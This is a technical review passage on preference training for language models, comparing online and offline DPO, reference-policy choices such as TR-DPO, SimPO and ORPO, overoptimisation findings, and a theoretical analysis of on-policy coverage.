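When the judge was the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO in nearly two thirds of comparisons. Human raters saw a smaller difference, with average scores of 3.41 and 3.46. Much of online DPO's advantage in the main experiment therefore came from using a stronger judge.

Fresh responses may still have helped, since the smallest judge's labels were probably worse than the human ones. In a separate test on helpfulness, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its judge, and this online model beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. The weaker model's labels may have been useful because judging two answers can be easier than writing a good one.

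Guo and colleagues also tested online DPO with the reward model from the AI-labelled two-stage run in place of the direct judge. This version still beat the two-stage run, but it won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the direct judge.

### How often to refresh the sampling model

Lanchantin and colleagues removed the labeller confound by using the same reward model or answer checker in their offline and online runs. They varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Offline training never refreshes it, so s is infinite. Iterative DPO typically trains on a whole dataset before generating new responses, which may mean hundreds or thousands of updates. Semi-online training refreshes the model more often, and fully online training refreshes it after every update (s = 1).

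The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks.

| s | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| ∞ (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 5 | Not tested | 58.5% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

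Most of the gain came from refreshing the sampling model at all, and refreshing it after every update was not clearly better than refreshing it every ten. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points, so the small differences among the finite values of s may be due to chance. GRPO scored close to online DPO in these experiments.

How large s can be depends partly on the size of the dataset. The instruction-following run had only 1,000 prompts, in batches of 32, so 100 updates would have covered every prompt about three times before the sampling model was updated. The mathematics run had far more prompts and was stable at s = 100.

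The instruction-following results are clearer evidence that fresh responses help than the mathematics results. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues reset the reference policy at each refresh in the semi-online and online runs but kept it fixed offline, so the offline run differed from the others in both its reference policy and the freshness of its responses. In the instruction-following experiments, they kept the reference policy fixed in every run, and the gap between offline and online training was larger.

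Less frequent refreshes are convenient when labelling is slow or needs separate software. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins. In each round, the policy generates a large batch of sequences at a high temperature for variety, several predictors score their properties, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs for several updates.

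Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how well different methods tolerate old responses. They generated between 1 and 64 batches at a time, then made one update on each batch. With 64 batches, the last update used responses from a policy 63 updates old. On Reddit summarisation with a 410-million-parameter model, PPO did best when every batch was fresh, but online DPO kept much more of its performance as the responses aged. It was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 batches. Larger policies tolerated old responses better, but a larger reward model didn't help.

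DPO probably tolerates old pairs partly because its loss doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. The policy computes the margin the same way for old and new pairs, whereas PPO has to correct for the age of a response with its clipped probability ratio. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that learning from the contrast between responses also helps, because supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses was much less robust. However, old pairs can still leave out mistakes that the current policy makes.

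### Generating and training at the same time

Text generation and training run best on different software. In one test by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a specialised library generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a standard training library. Engineers therefore often give each task its own processors. But if the two tasks take turns, each task's processors sit idle while the other task runs.

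Asynchronous training runs both at once:

1. The generator receives the latest weights and starts writing responses for the next batch of prompts.
2. Meanwhile, the trainer labels the previous batch of responses and updates the policy on it.
3. When both have finished, they exchange the new responses and weights.

Each update therefore uses responses that are one update old. Running generation and training at the same time reduces the time per step from the sum of their durations to the longer of the two, so it can save at most half the time. In a run with Llama 3.1 8B, generation took 21 seconds and training took 33, so a step took 54 seconds when they ran in turn, and the ideal asynchronous time was 33. The actual asynchronous time was about 39 seconds, partly because moving weights between processors took time.

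Both versions of this model beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. Asynchronous training reduced running time by 28% or 38%, depending on which of the two sets of times in the paper's tables is used. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes with asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes with synchronous training.

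The saving shrinks if one task is much slower than the other, but the idle processors can do extra work. If training is slower, the generator can write more responses per prompt and keep the best and worst. If generation is slower, the trainer can make several updates on the same batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that each option could speed up learning, but with a higher KL from the starting model.

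Long reasoning tasks add further delay because one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. Lambert notes that some newer systems fill each training batch with the most recently finished responses from many generators. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO fits this arrangement less easily, because it must wait for every response in a group before computing their advantages. Online DPO has a milder form of the same problem, since it needs at least two finished responses to the same prompt.

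Much older responses cause more problems for policy gradients. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few responses with very large probability ratios can then dominate an update. Lowering the learning rate when this happens kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a loss designed for old data and reports better speed and performance than online DPO.

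Generation and training can partly overlap without using responses from older weights. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) gives the generator new weights at the start of each iteration and uses only responses from those weights during that iteration. The trainer can process finished responses while the generator writes the rest, but the next iteration can't start until the last response is complete.

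## Keeping the reference policy fixed, moving it or dropping it

Anyone who trains a policy with DPO has to choose which model generates the responses and which model serves as the reference policy. These choices are easy to confuse because an online system may copy the latest policy into either role, but an engineer can update one without updating the other.

| | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
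|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Offline DPO | Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) |
| Fresh responses | Online DPO | Iterative DPO with resets |

### Fresh responses with a fixed reference

If π_ref stays fixed and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, fresh responses don't change DPO's ideal target. At the RLHF optimum, the implicit reward gap of every pair matches the true reward gap, so the average gradient is zero whichever pairs the policy samples. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that this optimum is a stationary point of online DPO. Fresh responses can still bring the trained policy closer to the target.

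Online IPO is different because its reward is the probability of beating whichever policy supplies the comparison responses. Suppose that labellers are indifferent between A and B, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. If every comparison response is C, A's win rate is 0.3 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. Once the policy has almost stopped writing C, A and B win almost equally often. The target of online IPO therefore depends on the policy itself. It is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat when both are penalised for KL divergence from the reference policy.

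The same paper introduces IPO-MD, in which the reference policy also affects the sampling. Responses come from a mixture proportional to π_θ^(1−m)·π_ref^m, and the IPO loss then updates π_θ against the fixed π_ref. (The paper writes the mixing weight m as β, which is the KL weight in this report.) At m = 0 this is online IPO, and at m = 1 all responses come from π_ref. Suppose π_θ gives three responses probabilities of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, and π_ref gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With m = 0.25, the mixture's probabilities are 0.14, 0.80 and 0.06, so the labeller sees the two rarer responses about twice as often.

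Sampling whole responses from this mixture is impractical, so the researchers approximated it by mixing the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles, using three random seeds and a 3-billion-parameter preference model as the labeller. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, online IPO's summaries beat IPO-MD's 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across comparisons. Both methods beat online DPO about 60% of the time. Mixing in the reference policy therefore had no measurable benefit over sampling from the policy alone.

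### What a reset does to the target

In iterative DPO, the policy at the end of one round usually becomes the reference for the next. If each round reaches its optimum, the first produces π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β). The second starts from π_1 and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_0·exp(k·r/β).

A single round with a KL weight of β/k has the same optimum. Resetting the reference therefore keeps the policy less close to the original model, even though β is unchanged. In the three-response example, where only B has a reward of 1 and β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

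| Rounds | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the latest reference | Reverse KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.896 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

The KL from the latest reference shrinks each round while the KL from the original model keeps growing, so an engineer who monitors only the first will miss most of the policy's movement. Under the original objective with β = 1, the policy scores 0.11 after three rounds, below the untrained policy's 0.30. This is a failure only if the original β expressed how far the policy should move, but if β was too large, resetting the reference corrects it.

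Labelling errors also accumulate when the reference moves to the latest policy each round. If the rounds use different reward estimates r_1 to r_k, the final policy is proportional to π_0·exp((r_1 + … + r_k)/β), which includes every round's errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of k, while the total true reward grows with k. A bias shared by every round, such as a labeller's preference for long answers, grows as fast as the true reward. With a fixed reference, the ideal target of the last round depends only on that round's labels.

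At the other extreme, an engineer can copy the policy into the reference before every update. Every margin is then zero when the gradient is computed, so every pair has a weight of β/2. The loss keeps pushing the two responses apart without weakening as the gap between them grows, and it no longer depends on the original model. On stored pairs, this is equivalent to unlikelihood training, which caused the policy to collapse in the original DPO experiments.

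### Overoptimisation without a reward model

One argument for moving the reference is that a fixed one doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in two-stage RLHF, with a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against it, and tracked the policy's gold score. This let them measure the gap between the training objective and the quality it was meant to represent without collecting more human labels.

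Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They fitted win rates with d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues had used the same form for gold scores. This form had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as it did. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that overoptimisation has the same cause with direct losses as with a separate reward model.

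Training metrics did not reveal the problem, since within each model size neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy appeared to predict quality slightly, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better responses.

Length explains part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of newly sampled responses on their length, and found that length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when a high β kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that separates the pairs. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

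### TR-DPO: moving the reference on a fixed dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed two ways to move the reference during offline training:

- A soft update follows every training step. It sets the reference model's weights to α times the policy's weights plus 1 − α times the old reference weights.
- A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

TR-DPO is named after trust-region methods, which optimise within a limited distance of a starting point and then move that point. The same updates work with IPO and KTO. Setting α to zero recovers the fixed reference.

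Gorbatovski and colleagues argue for moving the reference because of how the loss curves. The second derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the margin h is β²σ(βh)σ(−βh). With β = 0.1, this is 0.0025 at h = 0 but only 0.00045 at h = 30. They hypothesise that if both responses in a pair have started to lose probability, the flat loss makes this hard to reverse, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. Resetting the reference returns h to zero and restores the curvature.

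This argument is incomplete. A reset also restores the full weight on the pair, so it strengthens the push that may have caused the decline. It does not make the update more likely to raise the preferred response's probability than to lower the rejected one's. IPO's loss has constant curvature in h, yet IPO gained more than DPO from a moving reference in the main experiments. The curvature with respect to the model's weights can still change, but a simpler explanation is that each hard reset adds another 1/(2β) to the total margin IPO can reach.

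In the small test problem where a moving reference made unseen sequences less likely, it also raised the preferred sequence's average probability over 100 runs. KTO showed no overoptimisation on this problem, even with a fixed reference.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback prompts, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
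|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, after supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, after supervised fine-tuning | IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, after supervised fine-tuning | KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The gains look large, but some of the difference could come from the data or the training set-up. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024) rather than training those models themselves. For the Instruct model, they also chose each pair from eight sampled responses, compared with five in *SimPO*.

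The smaller experiments compared the methods more directly. GPT-4 judged Pythia models trained with TR-DPO (α = 0.6 for soft updates, τ = 512 for hard updates) against ordinary DPO on 500 prompts. On Reddit summarisation, hard updates won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0% with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but won 42.0% and lost 45.6% with the 12-billion-parameter one. Soft updates lost more often than they won at both sizes. With 500 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Hard updates improved IPO and KTO more clearly at 6.9 billion parameters, with leads of 14 and 15 points.

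A lower β would also let the policy move further, so Gorbatovski and colleagues compared fixed and moving references over a range of β on dialogue with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 scored the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two approaches scored about the same at low KL from the original model, but the moving reference scored better at higher KL and reached a higher peak. This is the strongest evidence that moving the reference does more than weaken the penalty, although it comes from 150 provocative prompts and an automatic judge.

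Soft updates with a large α remove most of the reference's usual effect. At α = 0.6, the reference moves 60% of the way to the policy after each step, so the margin reflects less than two steps of movement. Every pair keeps a weight near β/2, so training continues until the schedule ends instead of stopping once the policy has separated the pairs. The number of training steps therefore matters more than it does with a fixed reference.

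### Moving the reference in online training

In mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO was less stable when the reference stayed fixed at the starting model. Response lengths collapsed during training, and the validation reward was lower. When they instead copied the policy into the reference each time they refreshed the generator, lengths grew gradually. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse.

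They attribute the collapse to a split between very short and very long responses. Early in training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct, so they were often preferred. In the unstable run, this led to answers too short to solve the problems. That may explain why the policy drifted towards short responses, but not why a fixed reference made the drift worse.

The fully online mathematics run reset both the generator and the reference to the current policy after every update. Every margin was therefore zero when the gradient was computed, and nothing in the loss pulled the policy back towards the original model. The run was stable and scored about as well as those with less frequent resets. This is surprising if the reference's main purpose is to prevent collapse.

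The comparison doesn't show that a fixed reference is harmful in general, because a smaller β might have prevented the collapse even with the reference fixed. The DPO runs in mathematics used β = 0.1, while those for instruction-following used β = 0.01 and worked well with a fixed reference. GRPO reached similar accuracy in mathematics with a fixed reference and β = 0.001, although its KL penalty enters the loss differently.

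The type of labeller may also matter. An answer checker makes few systematic mistakes, so repeated resets accumulate less error. Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that when preference labels are noisy, a moving reference carries errors from one round into the next. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, resetting the reference after each round. Between rounds, a reward model labelled new responses, and they swapped a random share of the labels. The table gives win rates on dialogue against the fine-tuned starting model.

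| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with a merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, it improved in the second round and got worse in the third. On prompts from a different dataset, the drop with 10% of labels swapped was larger, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

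The last column shows Fu and Xue's remedy, a merged reference. They average the weights of the policies from all the rounds so far, including the starting model, and use the result as the next reference. They freeze the saved policies and train only one averaging weight per policy, so that the merged model favours preferred responses over rejected ones. An extra term penalises putting all the weight on one policy. A simple average also prevented the third-round fall, but its win rate at 10% noise was 63.7%, compared with 68.4% for the learned averaging weights.

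These results fit the idea that errors accumulate, but they don't isolate the reference policy as the cause. Each round also continues training the same policy on noisy labels, which could cause the damage by itself. A run with fresh labels and a reference fixed at the starting model would separate the two effects. Merging also added 7 points when the labels were clean, so correcting for noise can't be its only benefit.

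Random label swaps should not, on average, make training favour the worse response unless they affect more than half the labels. If a response should win 73% of the time, swapping 10% of labels still leaves it winning 68% of the time. The third-round fall at 10% noise therefore probably comes from fitting individual wrong labels in a dataset of 12,000 examples. More labels per prompt, or fewer passes over the same prompts, might help as much as a different reference policy.

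### SimPO and ORPO: losses with no reference

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes π_ref from the loss. Meng and colleagues define it as

−log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target for the difference in scores. Each score is β times the average log-probability per token. Suppose the averages are −0.8 for y_w and −1.0 for y_l, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The scores differ by 0.4, the expression inside σ is −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. The policy reaches the target when the averages differ by γ/β = 0.5, which makes a typical token in y_w about 65% more likely than one in y_l. The loss keeps falling beyond that point, so γ is not a stopping point like IPO's target.

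DPO's βh equals β·[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] minus the same expression for π_ref. The π_ref term is an offset that varies from pair to pair, depending on how much more likely y_w is than y_l under the reference policy. SimPO replaces this offset with a constant, γ, which is the same for every pair.

Dividing by length is necessary because longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities. Without the division, a long preferred response is at a disadvantage against a short rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division made the model write longer and worse responses. In DPO, the reference policy's log-probability also falls with length, so subtracting it offsets most of the effect of length.

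Meng and colleagues' other reason for dropping the reference is that a model generates text from π_θ alone, so training should compare the probabilities used in generation. After DPO, y_w had a higher average log-probability than y_l in only about half of the training pairs. This mismatch alone doesn't show that DPO produces a worse policy, because ranking stored pairs correctly doesn't guarantee good responses.

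Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term. Let p(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ·log σ(log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))]).

The first part, the fine-tuning part, raises the probability of the preferred response. The second compares the two responses' odds, and λ sets its weight. With the averages in the previous example, p is 0.45 for y_w and 0.37 for y_l, and the log-odds differ by 0.34. The fine-tuning part keeps the policy near the preferred responses. This gives some protection against displacement, but it also makes the policy depend on the quality of the data.

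The table compares length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models in Meng and colleagues' experiments. The base model trained on stored responses from other models. The Instruct model trained on pairs chosen from its own responses, which the researchers generated once before training.

| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
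| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Although SimPO has no KL penalty, Meng and colleagues report that its KL from the starting model remained low. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. None of these is part of the loss, so they may not keep a policy close to the starting model if it continues training on new responses. The later comparison of eight offline losses found much smaller differences between SimPO, ORPO and DPO once each was tuned.

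### Testing whether the reference is needed

SimPO and ORPO change several things at once, so their results don't show what the reference policy contributes. Liu and colleagues tested its contribution by removing π_ref from DPO and changing nothing else, which leaves the loss −log σ(β·[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)]). They also replaced π_ref(y|x) with the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to the response without the prompt. They trained with each loss from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tuned β separately for each.

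| Reference in the loss | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average response length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57 | 205 | – |
| Fine-tuned model, as in DPO | 16.25 | 359 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model without the prompt | 13.63 | 389 | 0.01 |
| None | 12.84 | 745 | 100 |

The version without a reference still improved on the starting model, but its responses were twice as long as DPO's. It gave the end-of-response token more extreme probabilities, but these differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

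Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximising the reward r plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over responses. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), as if the reference gave every string of tokens the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that chose 200 tokens uniformly at random would have an entropy of about 2,164 nats. Longer strings allow higher entropy, so an entropy bonus can favour length and gibberish unless something else restrains the policy.

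Tuning can change which method looks better. Liu and colleagues obtained a score of 14.03 from DPO at the usual β of 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01. ORPO's published score in a comparable setting, 14.7, falls between the two.

Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference. With Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as π_ref, the Mistral policy's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much stronger model, it fell to 15.37. A Tülu 2 policy, built on Llama 2, did better with the Llama reference (11.17) than with the Mistral one (7.85). They suggest that the reference has to resemble the policy, but this explanation is tentative because they tested only four combinations. With a well-matched stronger reference, the best β was 1, far higher than when the reference was the policy's own starting model.

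Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that the choice of reference mattered less. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with length-normalised DPO, using seven reference models with up to 14 billion parameters. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every weighted combination of all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one combination did better than the single references. They conclude that the reference is mainly a check on coherence and that the preference pairs supply most of the signal. However, they measured only how often the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly, which is a poor guide to response quality, so the two results may not conflict.

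### Online training without a reference

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) use the link between reference-free losses and entropy to ask whether SimPO's offline success carries over to online training. They show that SimPO follows from the entropy objective with the addition of length normalisation and the target margin γ, neither of which comes from the derivation.

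They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using RLOO and a separate reward model, rather than running SimPO online. In one set of runs, they subtracted the usual β times the log-ratio from each score. In the other, they instead subtracted β/|y| times log π_θ(y|x), which rewards the policy for responses it considers unlikely.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL-penalised training was stable, while every model trained with the entropy bonus overoptimised. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably with the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised, even at half that rate, and never improved on its starting point. For the smallest model, an entropy coefficient of zero worked about as well as any other value, so the stability came from the lower learning rate.

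Çağatan and Akgün argue that an entropy bonus, unlike a KL penalty, does not pull the policy back towards π_ref. As the policy makes a response much more likely than π_ref does, the KL penalty on that response grows and pushes its probability back down. The entropy bonus depends only on π_θ, so a garbled response with an average log-probability of −8 per token gets ten times the bonus of a fluent one at −0.8, no matter how rarely the starting model would have written it.

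Two further tests support this account. Tightening PPO-style clipping to 0.0001 did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from taking increasingly large steps. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalised unlikely responses, prevented overoptimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Some of the pattern may be chance, because each configuration had one random seed and, oddly, only the middle-sized model failed at the lower rate.

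An online version of SimPO could behave differently from RLOO. It would compare two fresh responses to the same prompt and give the pair less weight as the policy separated them, while RLOO's update doesn't shrink in this way. Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online mathematics run shows that a direct loss can train stably without holding the policy near the starting model, at least when an answer checker supplies the labels. Çağatan and Akgün trained their policies against a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit, so removing the reference is likely to do more harm there.

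## Why training on fresh responses helps

Training on fresh responses is easiest to justify when their labels carry new information, for example from a strong judge or an answer checker. Often, though, the labels come from a reward model that engineers fit to the same stored pairs an offline method would train on. These labels depend only on those pairs, so sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Even so, training on the newly labelled responses can produce a better policy than training on the stored pairs directly.

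### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied this puzzle in a controlled experiment. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training:

1. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model learned from human labels, then took the labellers' place and relabelled every stored pair.
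2. A 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model learned from the relabelled pairs.
3. In offline runs, the policy trained on the relabelled pairs directly.
4. In online runs, the policy sampled two responses, the proxy chose the better one, and the policy trained on that pair.
5. The gold model compared each trained policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

The offline runs used the gold model's labels, while the online runs used only the proxy's approximations of those labels. The policies also had 770 million parameters. They started from a model fine-tuned on both responses in every pair, so the stored responses were at first similar to the policies' own.

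The researchers plotted win rates against the reverse KL from the starting model on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chat Arena. In both online and offline training, win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. Online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain this advantage, because the offline results pooled several learning rates and values of β, with up to 20,000 updates, whereas the online runs used one setting and 4,000 updates.

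### Testing five explanations

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

Neither a wider range of responses nor the proxy's labels can explain online training's advantage, except possibly on Chat Arena. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. With the same responses and labels in random order, the new policy did little better than one trained on the fixed offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the earlier evidence that online DPO tolerates slightly old responses.

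**Data quality.** The poor quality of the stored responses does not seem to explain the weak results of offline training. The researchers took pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Under IPO's derivation, the trained policy should beat the policy that wrote the data, but the derivation assumes that the data can include every possible response. A finite sample from a specialised policy includes very few of the responses that the starting model would give.

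**Classification accuracy.** The proxy ranked pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size did using its log-ratios. But improving the policy's ranking may not improve its responses, since accuracy and win rate had little correlation among the offline runs. Online policies also wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they ranked fewer than 50% of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for offline policies. Each estimate used 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so this gap in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

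To test whether IPO's contrastive loss, which compares two responses, caused the gap, the researchers replaced it with "best-of-2", which fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on two of the three reported datasets, with Chat Arena again the exception. But this time, offline training on the shuffled online pairs matched online training, so the order of the data mattered for IPO but not for best-of-2. This may be because IPO also makes rejected responses less likely, which corrects a fault only while the policy still has it.

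As policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the gap between training on stored pairs and training online narrowed slowly. The gap between training on shuffled online pairs and training online narrowed faster on two of three tasks. Larger policies may therefore depend less on seeing responses in the right order, although the larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer updates.

### Ranking well and writing well

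The difference between ranking and writing comes from how each policy is trained. Offline training uses the same pairs throughout, so the policy can learn to rank them. But better ranking can come with likelihood displacement. In these experiments, the preferred stored responses became less likely in every run, most steeply offline, so probability moved to unlabelled responses.

An online policy trains on its own responses, which change with each update, so it has little chance to become good at ranking any fixed dataset. But each training pair compares two responses that the policy currently gives, and the update moves probability between them. Even so, no policy ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. A policy at IPO's theoretical optimum with Bradley-Terry preferences would rank them perfectly, so all the trained policies were probably far from that optimum.

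Tang and colleagues also varied the offline data by pairing responses from the starting model and from online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked best. A bigger quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. The original stored pairs, which also resembled the starting model's responses, were hard to improve on.

Together, these results suggest that a pair of responses is most useful when the current policy could plausibly have written both. This partly explains why sampling helps even though it adds no human judgements, since it applies what the proxy has learned to the policy's current responses. Another proposed explanation, the generation-verification gap, starts from the idea that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

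The experiments date from 2024 and used small models from Google's T5 family as policies, proxy and judge. They also evaluated the policies on prompts from the training set, so the gap may be a different size in current systems.

### Each batch makes the next one more informative

New labels from a reliable labeller bring a separate benefit. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a form of online DPO that samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, gets labels, minimises the DPO loss on that batch, and repeats. The reference policy stays fixed. Their main assumptions are:

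- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labeller draws each label with exactly the right probability.
- The policy is a linear softmax, π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of response features and θ contains their weights.
- Some set of weights θ* gives the optimal policy, and it lies within a distance R of the starting weights.
- The optimal policy's responses vary in every feature.

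A comparison gives information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by how much the features vary. Their coverage number C is the smallest value for which, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the optimal policy is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. A large C means the sampling policy rarely produces the differences that matter. C(r) is the largest C among sampling policies whose weights are within distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^(2r).

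After one update on n pairs, the new distance satisfies

r_new² ≤ a·C(r)/n,

where a depends on β, the number of features and some logarithmic terms. If the batch is large enough, r falls. That lowers C(r), so the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate.

To illustrate, we treat the bound as an equality, set C(r) = e^(2r), start at r = 3 and choose n so that a/n = 1/200. The last column shows the result of pooling the same number of batches, all drawn from the starting policy.

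| Batches | C(r) when sampling the latest batch | Distance, on-policy | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Offline learning would need about 345 batches to match five on-policy ones. But with batches a tenth of the size, the formula gives a distance of 4.5 after the first update, which is greater than the starting distance. On-policy learning needs a first batch large enough to make up for the starting policy's poor coverage.

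Kim and colleagues prove the general result for a target error ε in the weights. Writing C for C(R), and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the costs are:

- Offline: at least C/ε² labels in the worst case.
- On-policy: about log(R/ε) rounds, and max(R²/ε², C·log(R/ε)) labels in total.

These rates assume that β is about 1/R, which limits the range of the rewards. On-policy training still needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² for high precision, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies that number. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give a million labels offline and about 39,000 on-policy.

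The analysis also suggests using large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that avoids the dependence on C by drawing half its data from a distribution designed to vary every feature. It needs only two rounds, but it requires computing the design for every prompt in advance, which looks impractical for language models.

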